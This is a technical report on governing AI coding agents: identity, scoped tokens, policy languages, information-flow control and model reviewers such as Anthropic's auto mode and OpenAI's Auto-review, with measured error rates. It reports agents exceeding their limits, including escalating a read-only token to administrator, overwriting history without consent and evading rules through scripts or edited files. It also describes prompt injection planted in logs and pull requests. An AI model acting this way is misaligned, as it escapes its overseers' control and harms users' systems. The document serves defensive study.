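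Running an agent under the user's own identity is the easiest option to set up, because the user is already logged in. *Back to the Future*, Fisher's (2026) post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that sharing a user's credentials makes it hard to establish who carried out an action, according to the Japanese technology site @IT in *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊*. This can become a legal problem in areas such as finance, where a company may have to show who approved a payment. The agent can also use the user's accumulated permissions much faster than a person could.

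A shared service account separates the agent's actions from those of the staff, but if twenty engineers use the same agent, the database records all their work under one name. The account also needs enough permissions for all their tasks, so an agent asked to fix a spelling mistake can also alter the payments tables.

GitLab calls the third arrangement a composite identity. It links the agent to the person who gave the instruction, and GitLab grants access only if both have permission. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* lists the composite identity only for flows. Agents in the code editor, the command line and the web chat act as the human user, so the same instruction from the same engineer could leave a different record depending on where the engineer gave it.

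### Tokens for one task

An agent needs a credential to prove its identity, whichever identity it uses. Many programs use API keys that work for months, and anyone who copies such a key can use it. According to @IT, Fisher's post warns that these keys often end up in plain text in settings files and logs. The post recommends giving agents that run only briefly equally short-lived credentials that cover only what they need.

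A platform can create such a credential as a token, a piece of data that specifies what its holder may do. For the payments task, the token might name the engineer, the agent and the log service, allow the agent only to read the payments logs, and expire after an hour. The log service checks these details before returning any logs. OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access, defines how to issue and deliver tokens, and MCP uses it as the main way to authorise agents.

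Expiry mostly protects against theft, because someone who finds an expired token in a log can't use it. An agent can still do a great deal of damage in an hour with a valid token. DPoP, an extension to OAuth, makes a stolen token harder to use even before it expires, because the caller must also prove that it holds a particular cryptographic key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

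Limiting a token's permissions works only if the service that checks the token enforces the limits. In the OpenAI test, the agents started with a read-only token, but the flaw in the package proxy let them exchange it for an administrator token.

It is also hard to decide in advance what access a task will need. A NIST draft for public comment, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), raises this as an open question about agents whose actions nobody can fully predict. The payments engineer could not have known that the fix would involve a migration. One solution is to start with a narrow token and have the agent request more access when it gets stuck. Each request then needs a decision from a rule or a person. If requests are frequent, people will be tempted to issue a broad token at the start.

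### The confused deputy

A program becomes a confused deputy when someone with less authority gets it to use its authority on their behalf. Suppose a customer-support worker isn't allowed to read the payments database but can send requests to a shared agent that is. The worker asks for a customer's payment history, the agent looks it up under its service account, and the database allows the query because that account has permission. The worker may not realise that the information was off limits.

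Checking the user's permissions as well as the agent's solves this case, because the database would refuse the worker, but it doesn't solve prompt injection. If a customer plants an instruction in the payments logs, an agent reading them for an engineer could follow it, and the database would allow the change because the engineer is authorised to make it. Limiting the agent's permissions to what its task requires can help, since reading logs doesn't require permission to alter tables.

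In October 2026, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which sets out ten principles for systems that manage agents' identities. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that stopping a confused deputy requires several of these principles together. The agent needs authority delegated from a known person and no more access than necessary. The system must also keep the agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to try, and use fixed rules to decide access, so that a model's mistaken reasoning about a situation cannot gain it more access.

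### The intersection rule

An agent's effective authority includes only the operations that the user may perform, the agent may perform and the task allows. If U, A and T are these three sets of operations, the effective set is E = U ∩ A ∩ T.

In the payments example, suppose the engineer can do everything the service needs but is not allowed to read the fraud team's logs. The company lets its coding agents read any log, change test databases, push branches and deploy, but never change a live database. The task's token, which comes from a standard template for payments fixes, covers payments-related branches, logs and databases, including the fraud team's logs, but not deployment.

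| Operation | User | Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the payments logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Push the retry code to a branch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Run the migration on a test database | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Run the migration on the live database | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Read the fraud team's logs | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Deploy the new version | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

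The template is too broad, because fixing a timeout doesn't require access to the fraud team's logs or the live database. The limits on the user and the agent remove that extra access. The agent can still investigate the problem, write the fix and test it, but someone else has to change the live service. The table leaves out downloading the library because public registries usually don't require callers to identify themselves, so egress control has to determine whether the download is allowed.

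The rule works only if the agent has access to a single credential. If the engineer's database password is also in the sandbox, the agent can log in as the engineer, and the database will apply only the "User" column.

Sometimes it isn't obvious who the user is. An agent that updates dependencies every night has nobody waiting for the result, so the company has to name an owner and decide what happens when that person changes jobs. A colleague might also ask for another change in a comment on the agent's pull request. If the agent continues under the permissions of the engineer who started the task, the colleague may get it to do something they could not do themselves, which recreates the confused deputy problem. Starting a new run under the colleague's identity avoids this but adds some delay.

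Biometric Update reports that NIST received more than 600 responses to its draft and acknowledges that current standards and products do not fully meet all of the draft's principles. NIST plans demonstrations, followed by a practice guide. Many services still accept a single all-purpose API key and check neither the user nor the task. A company that depends on such a service can put a proxy in front of it to block operations the agent doesn't need.

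## Policy: deciding whether an action may run

A policy determines whether a proposed action is allowed, denied or referred to a person. The outcome can depend on circumstances that a standing permission doesn't account for, such as whether an upload contains customers' details.

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, their description of an open-source harness, write the decision as a function:

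D: T × A × Σ × P → {allow, ask, deny}

T is the set of tools, A is the set of possible arguments, Σ is the current state of the session, and P is the set of rules in force. For the payments migration, the tool is a database client, and the arguments are the script and the database's address. The state includes what the agent has already read, and the rules are the company's. Changing any of these can change the decision. For example, the same script might run without human approval if the address were that of a test database.

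The function always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but some of those inputs may come from the model. In one of Agentao's examples, a customer-support agent may send a reply without review if its confidence is at least 0.9. The model supplies that figure, so if it misreads the customer's message but reports high confidence, the reply can still go out without review. A rule is more dependable when it uses facts the model can't simply assert, such as the date or the server a command actually contacts.

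"Ask" also requires somebody to be available to answer. When a timer starts an agent at night, the organisation has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, and deny any action that would still need approval.

### The order of the rules

Several rules can match the same action, so a policy needs an order of precedence. Agentao checks its rules in this sequence:

1. Built-in safety checks deny actions that the harness never permits.
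2. If the session is in read-only mode, the harness denies any tool that can change something.
3. Restrictions set for this particular run can deny the action.
4. Rules from the user or the surrounding application can allow, ask or deny. The first match decides.
5. The presets of the current mode apply in the same way. One mode, for instance, allows file edits in the project but asks before broad shell commands.
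6. If nothing has matched, the harness asks when the tool requires confirmation and otherwise allows the action.

The harness checks hard denials before user rules because it stops at the first user rule that matches. Suppose a developer has allowed all database commands to avoid constant prompts. If the harness checked that rule first, it would never reach a company rule against deleting live tables. When the denial is checked first, a careless or malicious addition to the user's rules cannot override it. Within the user's own list, a narrow denial must likewise come before a broad allowance.

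The last step is fairly permissive. Agentao rejects tools it doesn't recognise, but a registered tool that no rule mentions can run unless someone has marked it as needing confirmation. The policy system in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks prohibitions before allowances and, unlike Agentao, blocks any call that matches no rule. Blocking by default is safer when a team adds a tool and forgets to write a rule for it, though the agent can't use the tool until someone writes one. Jin and colleagues report no measurements of how well their design works.

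Precedence can also magnify the effect of a small error in a rule. In *AgentWall*, Aravind (2026) tested his own policy proxy on 14 tool calls, and it made the expected decision on 13. In the other case, the proxy should have asked for approval before the agent deleted a temporary folder, but it blocked the command. A rule against deleting the entire disk checked only the first characters of the command, which were the same for both deletions, and the proxy applied denials first. The error was harmless because it blocked the action, but the same loose matching in an allow rule would have let unintended commands through.

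### Command rules and managed requirements

The configuration that OpenAI published in May 2026 includes two rules for shell commands, shown here without their written justifications:

```
prefix_rule(
  pattern = ["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]],
  decision = "allow",
)
prefix_rule(
  pattern = ["kubectl", ["get", "describe", "logs"]],
  decision = "allow",
)
```

A prefix rule compares the beginning of a command with a pattern, one word at a time. The inner brackets contain alternatives. The first rule allows Codex to view or list pull requests with `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, but does not cover merging them. `kubectl` controls Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. The second rule allows Codex to inspect those programs and read their logs, but does not cover deleting anything.

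According to OpenAI, commands allowed in this way run outside the sandbox without approval. Each rule therefore removes two other controls, and even these cautious examples carry some risk. A pull request may contain a prompt injection written by an outsider. A read-only command may also disclose sensitive data. For example, Kubernetes stores secrets, which an inspection command may return if the developer's account has access to them.

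Developers can edit their own Codex settings, including the defaults, so OpenAI keeps a separate set of requirements that they cannot override. One requirement lets developers choose between read-only and workspace-write sandbox modes but prevents them from turning the sandbox off. OpenAI distributes the requirements through its cloud service, Apple's device-management settings or local files, and can try different versions with different teams.

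### A general policy language

Prefix rules suit commands, but a company may want one set of rules for its agents, deployment tools and internal websites. General policy languages allow this by keeping the rules separate from the programs that apply them. Two widely used ones are Rego, the language of the open-source Open Policy Agent, and Cedar, which Amazon developed. A Cedar rule for the payments migration could look like this:

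```
forbid (
  principal in Team::"coding-agents",
  action == Action::"alterTable",
  resource in Database::"payments-live"
)
unless {
  context has ownerApproved && context.ownerApproved
};
```

The first word makes this rule a prohibition. In Cedar, one matching prohibition overrides all permissions, and Cedar also refuses any request that no rule permits. The `principal` line specifies who is asking, here any identity in the coding-agents group. The `action` line limits the rule to altering a table, and the `resource` line limits it to tables in the live payments database.

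The `unless` block makes an exception when the database's owner has approved. `context` contains further facts from the program that requests the decision. The block first checks that the approval field exists and then that it is true. The first check is necessary because Cedar skips any rule that causes an error, so trying to read a missing field would make Cedar ignore the prohibition.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that policy languages such as Cedar and Rego need additions before they can govern agents, because they judge each request separately, normally for a single identity, and answer only yes or no. The yes-or-no limit applies more to Cedar than to Rego, whose rules can return structured answers such as "ask the owner". In both languages, however, the calling program has to supply the session's history.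 Tallam suggests keeping the existing language for individual requests and adding a layer that records what has happened in the session.

### Where the decision takes effect

A decision has no effect until an enforcement point, the component that stops or releases the action, carries it out. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson described an ideal version called a reference monitor. The system must invoke it on every access, the programs it controls must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. Each of the usual places to enforce an agent's policy falls short somewhere:

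| Enforcement point | Always invoked? | Tamper-proof? | Small enough to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the harness (code that runs before each tool call) | For tool calls, but not for what a process does after it starts | Only if the agent cannot edit the hook or its settings | The hook may be, but the harness around it usually isn't |
| Gateway in front of tools | Only for tools connected through it | Largely, if it runs outside the agent's sandbox | Often, because it has one job |
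| Operating system | For every process it covers, including those that scripts start | Largely, unless the agent gains administrator rights or exploits a kernel flaw | The rule checker may be, but the kernel isn't |
| Cloud provider's access control | For every request to that provider's services | Yes, as far as the agent is concerned, unless its account can change the access rules | Customers can check their own rules but not the provider's code |

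Progent illustrates the gateway's weakness. A team can install it as a proxy without changing the agent, but the proxy misses any tools built into the agent. A team with access to the agent's code can cover those tools by adding Progent there.

The harness has the most information about why an action is happening, including the user's request and the agent's earlier steps. The cloud provider has little information beyond the identity, the operation and the resource, but the agent cannot use the provider's services without going through its checks. A company may therefore want a hook in the harness that takes the task into account, and a simpler rule at the cloud provider in case the hook misses something.

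### When a command hides its effect

Fixed rules have advantages over a model reviewer. People can read them beforehand, test them and expect the same result each time. A prompt injection may persuade a model that an upload is harmless, but it can't change how a rule compares two strings. Rules are also fast. Aravind's proxy averaged about 0.2 milliseconds per decision.

Rules about commands, however, have the same weakness as command blocklists, because the text of a command may not show what it does. If a rule allows every Python command, the agent can write and run a script that does almost anything the developer's account can do, including operations that other rules forbid by name. Blocking such commands isn't practical, because a coding agent has to run code.

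Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *ActPlane*. They took 38 rules from the instruction files of real software projects and had an agent generate 190 short sequences of work. The agent followed the rule in 76 of these and broke it in the other 114, either openly, through a script, or inside a file that looked harmless. Text patterns, a model that judged each tool call, and a system that tracked data between tool calls each detected only 34–40% of the violations. All three missed nearly every violation hidden in a file.

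ActPlane, which enforces rules inside the Linux kernel, detected 77.2%. The test focuses on indirect routes, so it favours a system built to catch them. ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 harmless sequences, nearly always because a model had translated the written rule too broadly. It slowed the tested workloads by 1.9–8.4%.

That translation is difficult because written rules leave out much of the detail needed to enforce them. Zheng and colleagues found 1,361 rules in the instruction files of 64 popular projects, and 83% of them concerned something a computer could observe. But nearly three-quarters of those depended on the project or the task. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" can be enforced only after someone identifies the right test command.

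ActPlane has an agent write the concrete rules because the agent has already read the project. The kernel accepts an agent's additions only if they leave the existing restrictions intact. A compromised agent could therefore write useless rules for itself but couldn't weaken the company's rules.

The message that follows a denial also affects what the agent does next. Agents went on to comply after 97.7% of detected violations when ActPlane explained which rule they had broken, but after 31.4% when they received only a generic error. Progent's default message encourages the agent to try other tools or arguments, while Agentao's tells it not to pursue a denied action by other means. Progent's wording may help an agent that got an argument wrong, but Agentao's is safer for an overeager agent that has just failed to deploy.

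### Harmful sequences of permitted actions

A policy that checks actions one at a time can allow a harmful combination, even if each decision is correct on its own. Tallam gives the example of a coding agent that is allowed to read secrets, which it needs for configuration work, and to open pull requests on outside repositories, which it needs to contribute to shared software. If it does the first and then the second, it can publish the company's passwords.

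In Tallam's Five-Plane architecture, a central "reasoning plane" decides whether an action may run, based on the agent's plan, its session history and the chain of people and agents that delegated the task. The other four planes are the company's existing controls on networks, identities, devices and data, and they enforce the decision. Without a central decision, each control could approve its own part of an action and none would check the whole action.

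Besides allowing or denying an action, the reasoning plane can pause it, defer it until some condition holds, modify it, refer it to a person or reverse it afterwards. It can also narrow what the agent may do for the rest of the session. In the example, reading a secret would remove the agent's authority to publish anything externally, so the agent would no longer be allowed to open the outside pull request.

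The architecture also ties approval to an action's effect instead of its name. A rule that requires approval for external email misses a calendar invitation that sends the same information to the same outsider. Tallam would require approval for any action that transmits information externally, whichever tool the agent uses. Similarly, the payments team should require approval for anything that changes the live service, since merging a branch may start a deployment automatically. Someone still has to classify the tools correctly, which is difficult for a tool as general as Python.

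Tallam built the core of the policy engine, which reached decisions in a few microseconds, but has not tested the whole architecture with a working agent. The rule about secrets also blocks harmless actions. An agent that has read a password cannot correct a spelling mistake in an outside project an hour later, even though the correction contains nothing secret.

### Tracking where data came from

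Information-flow control is more precise because it follows the data. The system labels each piece of data by source or sensitivity, passes the label on when a program copies or combines the data, and checks the label before the data leaves.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applied this idea to prompt injection. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, one model writes a plan using only the user's request. A second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted material such as web pages and emails. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call. An instruction injected into an email can distort a value, such as a summary, but cannot add a step to the plan.

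The separation makes agents somewhat less useful. Tallam reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, predicts that this gap will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The separation may be harder to apply to software work than to AgentDojo's tasks, because the payments agent must read untrusted logs before it can plan its fix.

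Progent, also from 2025, restricts tool calls without tracking data. A model reads the user's request and writes a policy for that task, and it can propose changes to the policy as the agent learns more. A change takes effect automatically only if every call the new policy allows was already allowed by the old one, which a logic solver checks. Any expansion needs approval.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues say task completion held steady, apart from a marginal drop for some models. But their tests approved every expansion of the policy automatically, so the mathematical guarantee did not contribute to these results. Most of the reduction came from the policies that the model wrote, and the initial policy alone lowered the share of successful attacks to 2.5%.

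*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that malicious tool results could lead the system to relax those policies. The check on expansions addresses the second problem if somebody reviews the requests. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, so reviewing those may be manageable.

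*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies information-flow control to shell commands. It runs each command on a temporary copy of the file system, records its system calls and holds back its network requests. It uses this information to work out what the command did, checks that against the policy, and then either makes the effects permanent or discards them. Tether can therefore check what a Python script actually does before the script affects the real system.

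In one example of how Tether enforces policy, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then repeats the upload command. The rule, in simplified form, allows an upload only if the file's label is no more sensitive than Public. The report starts as Public, so the first upload succeeds. The copy changes the report's label to Sensitive, so Tether blocks the second upload even though the command is identical. Copying the inventory through several temporary files makes no difference, because the label follows every copy.

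The agent could also read the inventory and type its contents into a new file, so Tether keeps a single label τ for everything the agent has read. Reading a file f raises τ to the combined level τ ⊔ σ(f), and any file the agent then writes receives at least the label τ.

Tether blocked every attack within its scope on two coding benchmarks, and wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs on one and 5.0% on the other. That scope excludes attacks that break no rule about data or privileges, and activity that Tether cannot trace in detail. Database queries are one example of such activity, which Tether can only detect and block as a whole. In the payments migration, it could therefore block the connection to the database but could not distinguish a safe change from a destructive one.

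Some false alarms are inherent in the method. If a script reads one file and writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first, even if it doesn't. Labels also accumulate. Once the payments agent has read customers' details in the logs, even its new retry code is labelled sensitive. Somebody has to be able to remove labels safely, which the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists as an unsolved problem.

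More detailed labels catch more attacks but can cause more false alarms. *SafeFlow* (2026), which describes a defence for groups of agents, reports that attacks succeeded 22.1% of the time with four labels and 8.9% with fourteen, while the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.4%. Protection may also raise running costs. *SPIDES* (2026) estimates that its version for web-browsing agents costs $0.37–1.42 per task, about twice as much as an unprotected agent, because it makes extra model calls.

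### A policy for the payments task

A small policy for the payments team could combine these ideas:

```
deny   change the live database    during the sales week
deny   connect to an outside host  if the session has read customer data
ask    change the live database    (ask the database's owner)
ask    deploy the service          (ask the service's owner)
ask    connect to an outside host  (ask the engineer)
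allow  read the payments logs      (then label the session "customer data")
allow  edit files in the workspace (except configuration files)
allow  fetch a package             from the company's own mirror
```

Denials take precedence over questions, and questions over allowances. The policy denies anything that no rule mentions. If the agent works through the task in the original order, outside the sales week, the decisions are:

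| Action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the payments logs | Allow | The task needs them. The session now has the "customer data" label. |
| Edit the retry code | Allow | The file is in the workspace and isn't a configuration file. |
| Download the library from a public registry | Deny | The registry is an outside host, and the session has read customer data. |
| Run the migration on the live database | Ask | The database's owner has to agree. |
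| Deploy the new version | Ask | The service's owner has to agree. |

The policy denies the download because the request's address could carry customer data out, as in a live web search, even though the download doesn't need to send any. If the agent had tried to download the library before reading the logs, the policy would have required the engineer's approval. Now the agent has to use the company's mirror.

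The policy also needs current facts about who owns the database and the service, which a service catalogue could supply. The owner's approval doesn't override the limits on the agent's own account.

No single enforcement point can apply all of these rules. A hook in the harness might receive only the name of a script and miss the migration inside it, so the database or a gateway in front of it has to enforce the migration rule. The deployment service should check deployments, and the operating system can protect configuration files. The egress proxy can block outside hosts, but it has no record of what the agent has read. To apply the customer-data rule, it has to get the session's label from the component that recorded the agent's access to the logs.

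## Approving single actions during a run

When a policy returns "ask", most agents request approval from the person who started the task. The harness pauses, shows the proposed command in a permission prompt, and waits for a yes or no. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval during the run in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began to offer a model reviewer that can approve or reject actions in the person's place.

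### What a permission prompt relies on

The case for approval prompts depends on the person reading the prompt, understanding what the command will do, and refusing if the effect is dangerous. A person who does all three will stop a dangerous command, whatever led the agent to propose it.

The person also knows things a reviewer cannot work out. Wang and colleagues argue that a request like "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user wants, and that no model can recover information the user never gave. In the payments example, only the engineer knows whether "stop the timeouts" included permission to deploy.

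Anthropic published data relevant to these premises in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The company had an interest in the result because it was arguing for replacing approval prompts.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for a whole task. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because careful users would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly every action were harmless. A plan appears once, before the work starts, and is written in ordinary language. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, since people may reject a plan because it is poor engineering rather than because it is dangerous. Still, the difference suggests that the same users are willing to refuse when they are given something worth reading.

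Many users have also changed their settings to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as broad. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission checks.

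OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts Codex with its protections off.

Even a user who reads an approval prompt carefully may not be able to tell what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a common way to delete old build files and compile a program again. What `clean` deletes depends on a file in the project. The prompt would look the same in both of the paper's test projects, but in one `clean` removes only the build folder, while in the other it removes the source code and the repository's history.

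**Refusing.** Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew was an evaluation, without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. (The command itself never ran.)

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People call this decline approval fatigue. After dozens of harmless prompts, approving becomes a reflex. But fatigue only partly explains why testers approved dangerous commands, since about five in six did so even when the command came early.

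The testers had little to lose because they were working in a test environment, not on their own code. An engineer might be more careful with a command aimed at their own payments database. Still, the experiment is hard to reconcile with treating a prompt as a dependable barrier. It also complicates Wang and colleagues' argument, because although the person is the only source of information about what they want, asking them hundreds of times a day is a poor way to get it.

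### How auto mode decides

Auto mode began as a research preview on the company's Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It sorts actions into three tiers and sends only the last to a model reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without review. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode sets aside broad rules, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the reviewer.
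2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review. Anthropic reasons that routine coding shouldn't wait for a second model, and that people can check the edits later through version control.
3. Most other actions go to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The review has two stages. In the first, a model is told to block if in doubt and gives a one-word answer. Most actions pass and run immediately. If an action is flagged, the model considers the same material again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer determines whether the action is blocked. Using the slower stage only for flagged actions saves time and money. Both stages originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by late November 2026 the default was Sonnet 5.

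The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It removes the results because they may contain prompt injections. If a web page contains instructions to send passwords to a stranger, the reviewer never reads the page but does see the agent trying to send them, which the user didn't ask for.

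When Anthropic tried other combinations, adding the explanations and results made the reviewer worse at spotting overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls let the fewest dangerous actions through, but the reviewer also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Without the results, the reviewer cannot check where the agent got its information. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the agent may have looked up the number or guessed it. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few selected facts. Before a Git command that could discard unsaved work, for instance, the reviewer now sees which files have changed.

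A separate check scans tool results, which the reviewer doesn't see, for possible prompt injections and adds a warning before the agent reads them. To succeed, an injection has to influence the agent despite any warning and then lead it to take an action that appears to match the user's request.

The reviewer follows written rules on what to block, including destroying data, weakening security and bypassing review. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, users can't override a "hard" denial, such as the one against sending private data outside, but they can override a "soft" one with a specific instruction. For example, "force-push this branch" is specific enough to authorise overwriting the branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" isn't.

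These rules change between versions. Auto mode blocked direct pushes to the main branch when Anthropic first described it. Later versions allowed routine pushes to main, and version 2.1.211 also allowed them to most other branches of the repository. A company that relies on a particular block should check that it still applies after each update, or write its own rule.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the harness sends the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person, or ends the run if nobody is there. This limits how long a compromised or overeager agent can keep trying variations on the same action.

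During a long task, an agent may hand part of the work to a subagent, a second agent that it starts itself. The subagent receives the first agent's instruction as if it were a user's request, so everything in it would look authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the instruction before the subagent starts. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer examines what it did and adds a warning to the subagent's report if something looks wrong.

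In the payments example, auto mode would let the agent edit the retry code without review. The reviewer would check the commands that read the logs, install the library, run the migration and deploy the service. The reviewer allows the agent to install packages that the project already lists, but this library is new. The default rules block production deployments, and the engineer's request to "stop the timeouts" doesn't mention one, so the agent should have to wait until the engineer explicitly asks for a deployment.

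### How Auto-review decides

OpenAI's Auto-review relies more on the sandbox. When Codex needs to do something that its sandbox forbids, such as connecting to the network, it sends a request to run that action outside the sandbox. The request goes to the user by default, or to a second Codex agent if Auto-review is on. The second agent reviews the request based on what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely consequences.

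Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| Step | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Asked to leave the sandbox | 720 |
| Approved by Auto-review | 713 |
| Denied by Auto-review | 7 |
| Continued by a safer route after the denial | 4 |
| Stopped to ask the user | 3 |

All 720 requests would have interrupted someone in the default mode, but only three did with Auto-review. This fits OpenAI's general estimate of about 200 times fewer interruptions. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and warns that the proportions depend on the work and the sandbox setup.

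OpenAI separates the two roles because the working agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval as another obstacle. The reviewing agent only decides whether the action should run. Like auto mode, it explains its denials, and Codex stops the run after repeated denials.

The two products leave different actions unreviewed. Auto-review doesn't check a command that deletes uncommitted work inside the workspace, because the command doesn't need to leave the sandbox. Auto mode would normally send that command to its reviewer. However, commands that Auto-review doesn't check still cannot reach the network or write outside the workspace. A command that auto mode wrongly approves can do both unless the user has also turned on Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the sandbox and auto mode as independent controls that users can combine.

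### Error rates in ordinary work

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. Its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Anthropic measured both when it introduced auto mode:

| Test set | Size | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls from Anthropic employees' real work | 10,000 | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
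| Real overeager actions | 52 | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a reviewer to spot.

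In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated a loosely related instruction as consent. For example, it accepted "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history, which the user had not mentioned. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This supports Wang and colleagues' point that the request often doesn't show whether the user has authorised an action.

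What these rates mean in practice depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose an organisation's agents make 10,000 tool calls, of which 10 are dangerous:

- Dangerous calls caught: 10 × 0.83 = 8.3
- Dangerous calls missed: 10 × 0.17 = 1.7
- Harmless calls blocked: 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40

About 48 calls are blocked, and 40 of them are harmless. Five out of six blocks would be mistakes even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, because harmless calls are so much more common than dangerous ones. The first stage alone would catch about one more dangerous call but block about 850 harmless ones, which explains why Anthropic accepts the extra misses.

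A false alarm usually means the agent has to make one more attempt, so 40 false alarms may be tolerable. The misses are more worrying for an organisation that uses agents heavily. At the same rates, a million calls would include 1,000 dangerous ones, and 170 of them would run. The assumed rate of 10 dangerous calls in 10,000 is only for illustration, and a team should substitute its own estimate.

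*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at Gusto, a software company and Anthropic customer, included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. The figure doesn't show how many of those denials were correct. If a reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one denial.

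Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 commands planted in front of the paid testers, far more than the testers did. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to just 943. Most of the commands that auto mode missed would have got past a person too, at least when the person saw only the usual prompt.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people choose their own mode and may use manual approval for riskier work.

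Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review correctly denied 90.3% of dangerous cases (its recall) in a test on synthetic overeager actions, a false-negative rate of 9.7%. It would have denied at least one action in 96.1% of a harder set of complete runs. OpenAI gives no sample sizes, and synthetic cases may be easier or harder than real ones, so the 9.7% doesn't show that Auto-review is better than auto mode.

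OpenAI measured usability by running Auto-review on requests that its employees had approved, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. People readily approve prompts, so some of the other 0.9% may have been right to deny, and that figure isn't exactly a false-positive rate.

### Why an independent test found 81%

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much higher false-negative rate in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. Each request had a definite set of permitted targets among similar ones that the agent was supposed to leave alone. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when other jobs had nearly the same name.

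Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in auto mode, inside containers with mock versions of the usual tools. It attempted 253 actions that changed something. Another model compared each with the list of permitted targets, and a person who rechecked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. Of the 142 unsafe actions, auto mode allowed 115, or 81.0%.

Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that the reviewer never saw. When the agent couldn't find the proper tool, it often edited the file that recorded the jobs or the stored objects. Because the file was inside the project, these edits ran without review. They account for 51 of the 115 misses. In an ordinary project, somebody can reverse an edit through version control, but here the file stood for the real jobs and objects. Some companies keep operational settings in files like these.

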